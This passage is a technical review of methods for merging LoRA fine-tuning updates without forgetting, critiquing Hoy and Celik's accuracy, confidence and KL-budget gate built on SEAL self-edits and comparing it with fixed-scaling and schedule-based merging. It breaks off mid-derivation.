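Training a model on a single passage of text teaches it little. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on passages from SQuAD, a collection of encyclopaedia text with questions. When asked the questions without the passage, the model answered 32.7% correctly before training and 33.5% after.

In SEAL, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares this list to a student's study sheets. The researchers then train a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, which they call a self-edit. This raised accuracy to 39.7%.

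Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write more useful notes. For each of 50 passages, the model wrote five self-edits. The researchers trained adapters on each one, tested the adapted models on questions about the passage, and kept the best of the five. They fine-tuned the model to produce notes similar to the ones they kept, then repeated the process with new passages. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% the same model reached with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The wording of the request mattered about as much as the reinforcement learning. Asking for rewrites of the passage instead of implications gave 49.4% accuracy before any reinforcement learning and 55.6% after two rounds.

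SEAL's reward depends only on the new passage, so training does not favour self-edits that preserve the model's earlier knowledge. Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on eight passages in turn, using one self-edit for each, and retested it on all the earlier passages after every update. Accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse completely. They suggest penalising such losses in the reward, or restricting updates to directions in the weights that do not affect old facts. Hoy and Celik leave SEAL's training unchanged and add a step that decides what to merge.

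They also kept the adapter settings that Zweiger and colleagues chose for learning one passage at a time: rank 32, ten passes over the data and a high learning rate of 0.001. The gate therefore receives candidate updates from a procedure tuned for learning, not retention.

### How the gate decides

Once the model has learned a passage, the questions about it become retention questions for later updates. The gate has no retention questions at the first update, so that update is applied without rescaling. Passages in SEAL's test set have about five questions each, so a gate on similar data would have about five retention questions at the second update and about 35 at the eighth.

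Let f(α) be the damage measured after merging the candidate with scale factor α, and let ε be the budget. The gate then works as follows:

1. Measure f(1). If it is at most ε, merge the whole update.
2. Otherwise, search between 0.1 and 1 for the largest α with f(α) ≤ ε. This is a binary search, in which each trial halves the remaining range, and it has five evaluations.
3. If the search finds such an α, merge α·BA. If not, discard the update.

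The developer can define f in three ways. The first is the loss of accuracy on the retention questions:

accuracy drop = max(0, accuracy of reference model − accuracy of updated model)

The second is the rise in bits per token when each model answers the questions and scores its own answers:

rise in bits = max(0, bits per token of updated model − bits per token of reference model)

The third is an estimate of KL(updated ‖ reference). The updated model generates the answers, and both models score the same tokens:

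sampled KL = (1/T) · Σ [log₂ p_updated(token t) − log₂ p_reference(token t)], with each probability conditional on the tokens before it

Hoy and Celik tried two budgets for each measure: 7 and 10 percentage points of accuracy, rises of 0.06 and 0.08 bits per token, and KLs of 0.5 and 0.7 bits per token. They do not explain how they chose these numbers. A later method with the same name, *STABLE: A Continual Learning Optimizer with Adaptive Drift Control* (2026), estimates a budget from the size of the weight updates during the first task. It otherwise works quite differently, because it limits the distance between weights during training and penalizes the model for exceeding the limit rather than forbidding it.

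#### An invented update

Suppose a shop's support model is on its third update, which teaches it that customers now have 30 days to return goods. The gate has ten retention questions from the first two updates. The reference model answers seven correctly and the updated model six, a drop of 10 percentage points. Bits per token fall from 0.50 to 0.45, which the gate counts as a rise of zero. The sampled KL is 1.5 bits per token.

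With a 7-point accuracy budget, the gate would have to shrink this update. With a bits budget, it would merge the whole update at once. With a KL budget of 0.7, it would start a search. If drift grows with the square of the scale factor, the search goes like this:

| Trial | Scale factor | KL, bits per token | Within 0.7? | Range still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.45 | yes | 0.550 to 1 |
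| 2 | 0.775 | 0.90 | no | 0.550 to 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.663 | 0.66 | yes | 0.663 to 0.775 |
| 4 | 0.719 | 0.77 | no | 0.663 to 0.719 |
| 5 | 0.691 | 0.72 | no | 0.663 to 0.691 |

The gate merges the update at a scale of 0.663. The largest scale that fits is 0.683, so five trials come close.

The gate has not checked whether the shrunken update still teaches the new return period, because none of its questions concern the new passage. Suppose the model originally gave the answer "30 days" with probability 0.01, the full update raises this to 0.95, and the log-odds change in proportion to the scale factor. The probability is then only 0.60 at a scale of 0.663, and 0.39 at 0.55. TRPO makes the equivalent check by also requiring the estimated reward to improve. A gate could do the same by adding a few questions about the new material and rejecting any scaled update that fails them.

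Hoy and Celik's procedure searches for a permitted update along only one line. They call this a projection onto the set of permitted updates, but a true projection would search in every direction for the closest one.

### Accuracy on a handful of questions

The accuracy drop is the easiest measure to defend because it measures something the developer wants to keep. It also had the largest total gain in Hoy and Celik's experiments. The name "exact match" is misleading, though, because the gate grades answers with a language model instead of comparing strings. SEAL's grader, GPT-4.1, accepts any wording that fully conveys the reference answer and does not contradict it.

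The main weakness is the small number of questions. One lost answer is a drop of 20 points with five questions and 10 points with ten, so a budget of 7 points allows no net loss at the second and third updates. As questions accumulate, the same budget allows more lost answers: one by the fourth update, with about 15 questions, and two by the eighth, with about 35.

Gains can also hide losses. If an update makes five correct answers wrong and five wrong answers correct, the measured drop is zero. A developer who cares about particular facts could instead count only the questions that the reference model answered correctly and the updated model gets wrong, but that count would include answers that flip by chance during sampling.

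A budget of 7 points also allows a proportionally larger loss when a model's accuracy is low. SEAL's best result with its standard prompt was 47% immediately after learning a passage. A model at that level would lose about 15% of its correct answers if its accuracy fell by 7 points.

Accuracy also misses damage that has not yet changed an answer, which bits per token and KL are supposed to detect.

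### Confidence is not knowledge

Hoy and Celik explain the budget of 0.08 bits per token as a requirement that the updated model stay about 95% as confident as the reference. The arithmetic is right, since 2^(−0.08) ≈ 0.946. If both models scored the same text, the updated model would give each token, on geometric average, about 95% of the probability the reference gave it. Over 20 tokens the loss adds up to 1.6 bits, which reduces the probability of the whole answer to about a third of its former value.

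But each model scores the answer it has just written, so the measure compares probabilities for answers that may differ. Suppose the reference model correctly answers that a warranty lasts two years and gives its tokens an average probability of 0.8, or 0.32 bits each. The updated model answers five years and gives its tokens an average probability of 0.95, or 0.07 bits each. Bits per token have fallen, so the measured damage is zero and the gate passes the update, even though the answer is now wrong.

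The problem is in the definition, so more retention questions would not solve it. When a model samples answers from its own distribution, the average number of bits estimates that distribution's entropy, or how spread out it is. Entropy does not measure which answers are likely. A model that has broken down into repeating one phrase can have very low entropy, because repetition is easy to predict. An update that makes an overconfident model suitably unsure can exceed the budget.

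A simple remedy is to score fixed text under both models. If the text is the correct answer to each retention question, a rise in bits means that the model has become less likely to give that answer. If the text is a sample of the reference model's own answers, the expected rise in total bits equals KL(reference ‖ updated). Both versions would catch the warranty error without requiring the updated model to generate anything. The second would also penalise corrections to the reference model's wrong answers, so correct answers are the better choice where the developer has them.

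### KL from a few sampled tokens

The KL measure avoids the warranty problem because the reference model also scores the updated model's answer. If the reference model assigned "five years" a very low probability, the measured divergence is large. However, the gate estimates KL only from the tokens that appear in the sampled answers.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) analyses this kind of estimate. The estimate is correct on average over repeated samples, but it varies a lot and can be negative, although the true KL divergence never is.

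A small example shows both problems. Suppose an update changes only one position in a 20-token answer. At that position, the updated model gives an odd token a probability of 0.02, while the reference gives it one in a million. Both models give the remaining probability to the usual token. The true KL at that position is 0.26 bits, or 0.013 bits per token over the whole answer. In 49 samples out of 50, the usual token appears, and the estimate for the position is −0.03 bits. In the other sample, the odd token appears and the estimate is 14.3 bits. That adds 0.71 bits per token over the whole answer, which exceeds the 0.7 budget on its own.

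With more questions, such an accident would have less effect on the average. Chen and colleagues used 100 examples to estimate KL in their tests of the forgetting law. The Hoy–Celik gate has about five questions at the second update, and SEAL prompts for short answers, so the average may cover only a few dozen tokens.

Hoy and Celik encountered extreme values, which they attribute to individual tokens to which the reference model assigned almost no probability. When they reported average KL per step, they excluded values more than five standard deviations from the median, as well as updates that the gate rejected. The averages therefore describe the better-behaved updates. Their published algorithm does not filter out extreme values, so one such token can still shrink an update or get it rejected.

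Amini and colleagues offer a better remedy than removing outliers. At each position, both models have already computed a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one can use all of these probabilities to calculate the exact KL for the next token, instead of using only the sampled token. In the example, the position would then contribute 0.26 bits every time the model reached it. Chance still affects which partial answers the model writes, but not the measurement at each position. Amini and colleagues prove that this estimate is also correct on average and never has higher variance than the simple one, and they report that it adds no computational overhead. When they compared GPT-2, a small language model, before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, this method gave the most stable estimates of all those they tried. A popular alternative adds a correction that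 keeps each estimate from going negative, but they found that its variance can be unbounded.

All these estimates assume that the updated model samples its answers from its full distribution. Hoy and Celik do not give the sampling temperature. If the model always picked its most likely token, the odd token in the example would never appear, and the average would not estimate KL.

### What a budget of 0.7 bits allows

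Even when measured perfectly, a KL budget of 0.7 bits per token can allow large changes in behaviour. Over a 20-token answer, it adds up to 14 bits, or 9.7 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any behaviour can change, but it gives no guarantee above 2 nats, and the total exceeds 2 nats at the fifth token. For a one-token answer, it guarantees that no probability changes by more than 0.49.

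To guarantee a change of at most 10 percentage points in 20-token answers, the budget would have to be about 0.0014 bits per token, roughly 500 times smaller than 0.7. With only a few dozen sampled tokens, random variation in the estimate would usually exceed such a small value. The 0.7 budget therefore does not by itself guarantee a limit on behavioural change, and the gate's effect on behaviour has to be measured.

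Averaging over tokens can also hide factual errors, because a fact often depends on one or two tokens in an answer. Suppose the updated model gives a wrong date a probability of 0.9, the reference gave it 0.001, and the rest of the sentence is unchanged. When the date appears, it contributes 9.8 bits. The average is 0.49 bits per token in a 20-token sentence, so the update passes, but 0.98 in a 10-token sentence, so the same error fails. A developer could reduce this effect by comparing the total divergence of each answer, or by giving more weight to the tokens that state the fact.

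### The search for a scale

The binary search finds the largest scale that fits the budget only if drift grows steadily with the scale, because it never tests a scale larger than one that has failed.

For the bits measure, this assumption can easily fail. Suppose an update moves the model from 95% confidence in one answer to 90% confidence in another. At some intermediate scale, the model gives both answers equal probability, and its entropy is one bit. If answers are one token long and log-odds change in proportion to the scale, the measure rises by 0.18 bits at full strength but by 0.71 at a scale of 0.55. With a budget of 0.08, the search fails at 0.55 and at every smaller scale it tries, since the rise is 0.16 even at 0.13. The gate then rejects the update, although the full version was closer to passing than most of the scaled ones. Accuracy can also change irregularly with scale, because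 a partly merged model may give a wrong answer that neither endpoint would give.

A smooth increase is more plausible for KL, at least for small updates, but Hoy and Celik's own records fit it badly. With the 0.7 budget, the gate checked 84 candidates, seven in each of 12 runs. It rescaled 15 and rejected nine. The mean scales they report imply that the rescaled updates kept about 92% of their strength on average. If drift declined smoothly as updates were scaled down, one would expect some to fit at 0.3 or 0.5. Instead, nearly all either fitted at close to full strength or did not fit at any scale the gate tried.

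Random variation could partly explain these results. If an unlikely token pushed the first measurement over the budget, a fresh set of answers at a slightly smaller scale could easily pass, which would account for the scales near 1. Random variation explains the rejections less well, because each rejection required a failure at every trial. The individual measurements from the searches would settle the question, but Hoy and Celik do not report them.

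A more robust search would measure a fixed grid of scales, such as 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and use exact KL at each token position. This would require about twice as many evaluations, each of which needs answers to every retention question. Hoy and Celik already list the added computation as a limitation. Another option, which takes less computation, is to measure the final choice again on fresh answers before merging it.

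### Which model is the reference?

Hoy and Celik's formulas compare the updated model with a "base (reference) model". This could mean the original model or the one produced by the previous merge, and the two choices give very different protection. The introductory page of their code repository does not specify which.

Their results suggest that the gate compares each candidate with the previous model. The captions describe the divergence for each step as drift "between consecutive models". In the runs with a KL budget of 0.7, the final model's average divergence from the original was 1.56 bits per token, more than twice the limit. If the gate had compared every candidate with the original, the last merge should not have left the model so far over budget, unless the final measurement used very different questions.

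The pattern of rejections also suggests that the gate did not compare each updated model with the original. Rejections became rarer over the sequence: the gate rejected the second update in three of the 12 runs and never rejected the seventh or eighth. Comparison with the original model would explain why the gate rejected some updates at every scale, because shrinking the newest update cannot undo drift from earlier ones, but it would also have made rejections more common as drift accumulated.

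The budget therefore almost certainly applies to each update separately and resets after every merge. It doesn't limit the total distance from the original model. The same presumably holds for accuracy, so a gate with a 7-point budget could allow a loss of 7 points, then another 7 from the new, lower level. The first update has no limit.

### A different quantity from the forgetting law

Hoy and Celik cite the forgetting law of Shenfeld and colleagues to justify measuring KL, but their gate measures a different divergence. The law concerns KL(original ‖ updated) on inputs from the new task, while the gate measures KL(updated ‖ reference) on questions about old material. The law also compares each model with the original, whereas the gate's reference almost certainly changes with every merge.

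The most important difference is in the inputs. The law uses divergence on the new task to predict losses on unrelated abilities, whereas the gate's retention questions cover only the passages from earlier updates. The gate would accept a candidate that ruined the model's programming ability but preserved its answers about those passages, and the forgetting law gives no reason to expect otherwise.

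For the facts the retention set covers, though, measuring divergence on old questions is more direct. Low divergence on a question means that its answers have changed little, so no empirical law is needed. Limiting divergence there also doesn't conflict with learning, as a strict limit on the new material would, because the ideal divergence on old questions is zero, apart from corrections. A developer who wanted to protect other abilities could add questions about programming, refusals or anything else to the retention set, and could use them from the first update onwards.

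The direction of the divergence seems to matter less on average, since both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the MIT group's toy experiment. But for a single fact, it can determine whether an update passes. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and a particular wrong answer 0.1, and an update lowers the right answer to 0.0001 and gives the rest to the wrong one. The divergence is 3.3 bits with the updated model first and 11.5 bits with the reference model first. If this change affects only one token of a five-token answer, the averages are 0.66 and 2.3 bits per token. The gate puts the updated model first, so this update would pass a budget of 0.7, because the reference model already gave the wrong answer a fairly high probability.

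*BACAM* (2026), a method for merging models trained as agents, uses one direction of KL divergence for learning new behaviour and the other for preserving old behaviour. Its average success rate over four kinds of task was 62.8%, compared with 60.9% when it used only forward KL and 62.1% when it used only reverse KL. Using only forward KL made a larger difference on tool use, where it reduced the success rate from 38% to 30%.

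## What eight gated updates showed

Hoy and Celik tested the gate on Qwen2.5-7B. In each run, they drew eight passages at random from SEAL's SQuAD-style data and taught them to the model one after another. They tried two budgets for each of the three damage measures and did 12 runs with each of these six settings. After each run, they asked the model questions about all eight passages without showing it the text, and compared its scores with the original model's.

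For each position in the sequence, they averaged the change in accuracy over the 12 runs. The summed gain in the table below is the sum of these eight averages. The next-to-last column is the sum of the average divergences between consecutive models for updates two to eight, since the paper gives no figure for the first. Total KL compares the final model with the original. Both divergence figures are in bits per token, and the ± figures are standard errors.

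| Gate and budget | Summed gain | Points per passage | Per-update KL, summed | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7 points | +0.397 | +5.0 | 2.08 | 1.387 ± 0.093 |
| Accuracy, 10 points | +0.330 | +4.1 | 2.46 | 1.457 ± 0.085 |
| Bits, 0.08 | +0.216 | +2.7 | 1.90 | 1.348 ± 0.067 |
| Bits, 0.06 | +0.147 | +1.8 | 1.75 | 1.835 ± 0.640 |
| KL, 0.7 | +0.154 | +1.9 | 2.54 | 1.560 ± 0.083 |
| KL, 0.5 | −0.201 | −2.5 | 2.31 | 1.458 ± 0.053 |

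### A gain of five points

The accuracy gate with a 7-point budget had the largest gain. Average accuracy rose 5 points, from 33.5% to 38.5%, a relative gain of about 15%. Hoy and Celik call this a 40% improvement in their conclusion, but that figure comes from 0.397, which is the gain summed over eight passages.

The chart of cumulative gain is also easy to misread. According to the table captions, all the scores come from the final model, so the chart doesn't show the model improving from one update to the next. The curve rises because each step adds another passage's gain to the sum. The accuracy gate leads throughout the chart, but it had the largest gain of the three gates shown on only four of the eight individual passages.

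The gain also mixes two things that a gate is supposed to trade against each other. For any passage,

final accuracy − original accuracy = (accuracy just after learning it − original accuracy) + (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning it)

The first bracket is mostly learning, and the second is the effect of later updates, usually forgetting. Hoy and Celik report only the total, so a gain of 5 points could mean that the model gained 5 points and kept them all, or that it gained 14 and lost 9. Both are plausible, given that single updates in the SEAL experiments produced gains of 7 to 14 points.

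Accuracy on the eighth passage suggests how much the updates taught the model, because no later update could have reduced it. Averaged over the six settings, it rose by only 1.5 points. Shrinking explains little of this, since five of the six settings merged the eighth update at an average of 88% or more of its strength. The original model already answered between 45% and 50% of these questions correctly, which left less room for improvement, and there were only 12 such passages, so the result may not be reliable. If it is, the small overall gains are partly due to updates that taught the model little in the first place, which no retention gate can fix.

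Hoy and Celik's abstract states that gating reduced forgetting. Showing this would require merging the same updates without a gate, and their tables contain no such sequence. The closest comparison is the ungated eight-passage test by Zweiger and colleagues, in which accuracy on earlier passages declined without collapsing. The damage can be much worse over longer sequences. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied SEAL-style updates to 100 SQuAD passages in turn. The final model correctly answered 1.30% of the questions about earlier passages, compared with 28.17% for the original model. Accuracy just after each update averaged 13.70%, so the model had also become worse at learning. A gate that prevented even part of this damage would be valuable, but eight updates are too few to tell whether Hoy and Celik's gate would.

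### Merged, shrunk and rejected updates

Each setting had 84 gated updates. The last column below is the average scale factor, counting a rejected update as zero.

| Gate and budget | Merged in full | Rescaled | Rejected | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 7 points | 43 | 41 | 0 | 84% |
| Accuracy, 10 points | 51 | 33 | 0 | 87% |
| Bits, 0.08 | 34 | 50 | 0 | 83% |
| Bits, 0.06 | 23 | 59 | 2 | 70% |
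| KL, 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 9 | 88% |
| KL, 0.5 | 42 | 25 | 17 | 77% |

The looser accuracy gate and the looser KL gate let through almost the same total amount of change, but they cut it in different ways. The accuracy gate shrank 33 updates to about two thirds of their strength on average and rejected none. The KL gate left most updates almost unchanged and rejected nine. For a developer, slightly weakening many updates may leave every new fact a little less secure, while rejecting an update means that the model learns nothing from that passage.

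However, rejections cannot explain why the tighter KL budget ended with a loss, because a rejected update leaves the model unchanged. A gate that rejected every update after the first, which was ungated, would finish close to the original model's score. So either the updates that passed the 0.5 budget did more harm than good on these questions, or the loss of 0.201 is due to chance.

Chance clearly affected individual decisions. At the second step, every setting has the same history of one ungated update followed by one candidate. The passages were almost certainly the same too, because Hoy and Celik list a single random seed and the original model's scores nearly match across settings. Any update that fits a budget of 0.06 bits also fits a budget of 0.08, so the looser gate should have merged at least as many updates in full. It merged one of 12, and the tighter gate merged five. The two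 KL budgets show a smaller reversal, with four full merges at 0.7 and five at 0.5. Repeating the same update evidently produced different decisions, because either the training or the measurements varied.

### Drift under the six settings

Neither KL gate ended with less total drift than the 7-point accuracy gate or the looser bits gate, although those two don't measure KL. The 0.7 budget was too loose to affect most updates. The updates merged under it diverged by an average of 0.36 bits per token, about half the limit.

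Tightening the budget to 0.5 reduced total KL by only 7%, from 1.560 to 1.458. The standard error of that difference is about 0.10, as large as the difference. The summed gain of 0.154 became a loss of 0.201. If both changes are real, this was a very poor trade, but neither is large compared with its error.

The KL budget resets after every merge, so it did not cap cumulative drift. Under the 0.7 budget, the per-update divergences, excluding the first update, add up to about 2.5 bits per token, compared with a total divergence of 1.56. That sum somewhat overstates the drift added at each step because the averages leave out rejected updates. Counting those as zero reduces it to about 2.3.

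The total divergence after eight updates was well below the sum of the divergences measured for each update. The two figures need not match, but the total would have been far above the sum if all eight updates had pushed the model in the same direction. Later updates probably reversed some of the changes that earlier ones had made. That would slow the drift, but it could also mean that the model lost facts it had just learned. Alternatively, the two measurements may have used different questions.

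#### One extreme run?

The tighter bits budget seems to have increased drift, with a total KL of 1.835 against 1.348 for the looser one. Its standard error of 0.640 is about ten times that of the looser budget, which suggests that one or a few runs account for the high average. Eleven runs at about 1.2 bits and one at about 8.9 would reproduce both the mean and the error. In that case, the tighter budget would have slightly reduced drift in a typical run, while one model moved extremely far from the original under a gate that checks only confidence. Hoy and Celik do not publish the individual values needed to confirm this.

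They excluded KL values beyond a cutoff of five standard deviations from the median, which makes the drift figures harder to interpret. After they also removed rejected updates, between nine and 12 values remained at each step. For total KL, the cutoff removed one value across all the settings. They do not explain how they calculated the standard deviation, but they cannot have simply used all 12 values at a step, because no number in a set of 12 can be five standard deviations from that set's median. The exclusions matter because a developer would want to know how often a gate lets an extreme update through, and an average that leaves those updates out cannot show this.

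### The ranking of the gates is unsettled

Hoy and Celik conclude that the choice of measure strongly affects performance and that accuracy works best. They give a standard error for each score but none for the summed gains. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual formula for a difference between two independent scores, which takes the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Extending it to all 16 scores behind the best result gives a rough estimate:

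√(0.066² + 0.095² + … + 0.075² + 0.070²) ≈ 0.29

The gain is then 0.397 ± 0.29, with a 95% interval from about −0.17 to +0.97. The other five gains have errors between 0.27 and 0.29.

This calculation treats the scores as independent, which probably makes the error too large. The original and final models answered questions about the same passages, and a passage that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Miller recommends comparing two models question by question so that this shared variation cancels out. The analysis should also group SQuAD questions by passage, because answers about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. In one reading test with this structure, ignoring the grouping made the standard error about three times too small. Hoy and Celik seem to have avoided that mistake, because their standard errors are about as large as they would be if each of the 12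 passages at a position counted as one observation.

A question-by-question comparison would require the individual results, so the spread of the gains across the eight positions has to serve as a crude substitute. Pooled over the six settings, this spread implies an error of about 0.16 for each summed gain. By this estimate, the best accuracy gate did leave the model better informed than it started. But the estimate misses damage that affects a whole run, because one model answers the questions about all eight passages, and if it is badly damaged, all eight scores fall together.

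The ranking is uncertain by either estimate. In the main comparison, the accuracy gate beat the KL gate by 0.24, with an error of about 0.40 by the first method and 0.23 by the second. The largest gap, 0.60 between the 7-point accuracy gate and the 0.5-bit KL gate, is 2.6 times its error by the second method. That would be convincing if Hoy and Celik had chosen this comparison in advance, but it is the most extreme of 15 pairs.

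#### Noise in the starting scores

The original model is the same in all six settings, so its summed score should be too, but the score ranges from 2.559 to 2.697. Many of the differences at single positions are about 0.017, which is how much one changed answer on a five-question passage shifts an average over 12 runs.

That range of 0.138 is nearly as large as the gain of the looser KL gate, and it is enough to reverse the order of the two bits budgets. The final models under the looser bits budget scored slightly lower than those under the tighter one, 2.789 against 2.809. Its reported gain is larger only because the original model happened to score worse in that set of tests. Using one common starting score for all six settings would remove this problem.

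More answers per question would help too. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. In direct comparisons between two models, the second kind was usually larger, and averaging several answers reduces it. On a programming test with 164 questions, pairing the results and averaging the answers reduced the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

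The language model that grades the answers can add its own errors. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors in tests of safety and political ideology were 53 to 70% too small when calculated without sources of variation such as the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions. The effect is probably smaller for short factual answers graded against a reference answer. A grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient would also affect all six settings in much the same way.

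#### The better of two budgets

The paper's main text shows only the better of the two budgets for each measure, and the other results are in an appendix. This selection makes every gate look better, especially the KL gate. Averaged over both budgets, the summed gains are +0.364 for accuracy, +0.182 for bits and −0.024 for KL.

The order is the same as in the main text, and the two accuracy settings ranked first and second out of six. This is the paper's best evidence for preferring accuracy. If the measure made no difference, the two accuracy settings would take the top two places by chance one time in 15, and two settings with the same measure, whichever it was, would do so one time in five.

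The accuracy gate also had an advantage that would not carry over to other uses. It chooses scale factors by the model's score on the retention questions, and the final test apparently reuses those questions for the first seven passages. Some of its lead may therefore come from selecting updates that happened to do well on the test. The eighth passage avoids this problem because its questions were never used as retention questions. The accuracy gates gained the most there too, 6.5 and 10.3 points, but with 12 passages the errors are about 10 points. Separate test questions about the same passages would show whether the gate protects the facts or only the answers it checks.

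Hoy and Celik also present their results as evidence that similar drift can go with different accuracy. The clearest example is in the appendix, where the 10-point accuracy gate and the 0.5-bit KL gate ended with almost identical total KL (1.457 and 1.458), but one gained 0.330 in accuracy and the other lost 0.201. If that difference is real, total KL is a poor guide to what a model retains, at least among updates from the same kind of training. Weak correlations in other experiments with similar candidates also suggest this, but the errors in this experiment are too large for its results to add much support.

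### Cost, strictness and scope

Hoy and Celik acknowledge two limitations besides the extra computation, which could become significant in large deployments. A strict gate can reject an update that slightly exceeds the budget but would have helped overall, so they suggest budgets that adapt to the importance of the task. They also tested only SQuAD-style facts and call for broader benchmarks.

Fixing the statistical problems would take fairly little compute. By the smaller error estimate, about 80 runs per setting would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference the size of the one between the accuracy and KL gates in the main comparison. That is roughly seven times as many runs as Hoy and Celik did, and their experiments took about 20 hours on two A100 GPUs. An ungated sequence would take less compute than any gated one because it skips the tests and the search for a scale factor.

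## Merging adapters without a gate: fixed scaling as a comparison

A developer can limit updates by multiplying each one by the same factor before merging it. This requires no retention questions or other measurements, and almost no computation. None of Hoy and Celik's six settings used a fixed factor, so their results cannot show whether a gate helps by measuring damage or simply by making updates smaller.

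### Four adapters at half strength

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, downloaded four public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. The adapters covered mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. The researchers added all four to the model at different strengths and tested it on GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (programming) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

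| Strength of each adapter | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no merge) | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| 1 (plain merge) | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.598 | 0.174 |

The standard errors are about 0.013, 0.039 and 0.016. Halving every adapter removed nearly all of the damage to GSM8K and almost two thirds of the damage to HumanEval. The GSM8K score was lower at a scale of 0.3 than at 0.5, although the weights had changed less. That gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, but if it is real, such an irregularity can lead a gate's binary search to the wrong scale.

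Each adapter was trained separately on the original model, and the merge summed the four changes, so this was not sequential fine-tuning. The order of the adapters made no difference to the final weights, and no adapter could build on or undo an earlier merge.

Retention was also unusually easy here, because no adapter improved GSM8K scores beyond noise when Aharon and colleagues tested each one alone. A scaling factor of zero would have done as well on that benchmark as any other. We also can't learn much from the experiment about how scaling reduces learning, because the adapters had learned little to begin with. On its own, the mathematics adapter raised the MATH-500 score by one point, which is less than the standard error, and the programming adapter lowered the HumanEval score by three.

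In a smaller test on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a mathematics adapter alone raised the GSM8K score from 0.498 to 0.527, while a general language adapter alone lowered it to 0.365. Merging both in full gave 0.447, and merging both at half strength gave 0.492. Half strength almost restored the original score but lost the gain from the mathematics adapter. Fixed scaling applies the same factor to both adapters, but a gate that tested each one separately could have merged the mathematics adapter in full and shrunk or rejected the language adapter.

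### A defective adapter can look like forgetting

Before merging, Aharon and colleagues checked that each adapter's configuration file named the exact base model and that the adapter changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Two candidates for the Llama experiment failed. One changed the weights so little that it had practically no effect. The other appeared on a public site as an adapter for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3.

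When the researchers replaced two of the four good adapters with the Llama 3 adapter and the near-empty one, the GSM8K loss from plain merging rose from 9.2 to 21.7 points. (The 9.2 differs slightly from the table because they reran the test with newer software.) Almost all of the extra loss came from the Llama 3 adapter. Adding it to the four good ones lowered the score from 0.615 to 0.381, while adding the near-empty one lowered it by 0.3 points.

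Aharon and colleagues blame the mismatch between base models. However, this adapter's weight change was also nearly three times as large as that of any adapter they accepted, and they report no test of it on Llama 3, where it might have done damage too. Either way, an experiment that included it would greatly overstate how much forgetting ordinary merging causes. It would also make any gate that rejected the adapter look more useful than it is, since checking one line of a configuration file would have been enough to reject it.

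A KL gate might not have rejected it. Aharon and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without each adapter on ten short prompts:

| Adapter | KL on short prompts | Change in GSM8K, points |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.42 | −4.7 |
| Llama 3 adapter | 0.10 | −23.4 (added to the four good ones) |
| Medicine | 0.06 | +1.6 |
| Programming | 0.04 | −2.2 |
| General language | 0.01 | −5.3 |

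Any KL limit that excluded the Llama 3 adapter would also have excluded the much less harmful mathematics adapter. The general language adapter had the lowest KL and did the second-most damage. Ten prompts with one token each are a very weak test. A set of mathematical retention questions would have shown a 23-point loss.

### What a fixed factor costs

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) provide better evidence about what is lost by scaling. They fine-tuned two models, one with three billion parameters and one with four billion, on each of seven tasks, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 were at least three percentage points lower than before fine-tuning, and 55 were at least three points higher.

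Scaling the updates by one fixed factor recovered 76% of the losses on average but kept only 56% of the incidental gains. Accuracy on the trained task stayed at 97.5% of the fine-tuned model's. Because this figure is a share of total accuracy, it understates how much of the improvement was lost. If training had raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, for example, the scaled model would score 78%, keeping 8 of the 10 points gained.

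Abro and Tahir did better by choosing which part of each update to keep. Their method splits the change in each weight matrix into components and discards the small ones, which they treat as noise from training. It recovered 81% of the losses and kept 73% of the incidental gains, with almost the same accuracy on the trained task. Like fixed scaling, it needs no data. A gate that only rescales updates cannot select components this way, however well it measures damage.

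### Schedules and computed factors

In a long sequence, the best factor may change between updates. *Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025) uses a schedule that depends only on an update's position. After the i-th task, part of the merged adapter moves 1/√i of the way towards the newly trained one, a fraction of 0.71 for the second task and 0.26 for the fifteenth. On a sequence of 15 tasks with Llama-2-7B-chat, average final accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 68.7% for plain sequential fine-tuning and 78.1% for training on all tasks together. Not all of the gain comes from scaling, because the method also changes how each new adapter starts its training.

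The schedule outperformed constant factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on all three benchmarks Qiao and Mahdavi tried. Among the constants, 0.9 beat 0.1 on the simplest benchmark, while smaller values did better on longer or more complex ones. Comparing a gate with one badly chosen constant would therefore overstate the gate's benefit.

Gu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning*, instead calculate the factors from estimated losses. Suppose training on the new task changes one weight by d, and u is the change to merge. Near a minimum, a loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it. Let F_old and F_new describe how steeply the losses on the old tasks and the new task rise for that weight. The method chooses the u that minimises

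½ · F_old · u² + ½ · λ · F_new · (u − d)²

The first term estimates the damage to old tasks, and the second estimates what the new task loses if the merge leaves out part of the update. The coefficient λ sets the importance of the new task. Setting the derivative to zero gives

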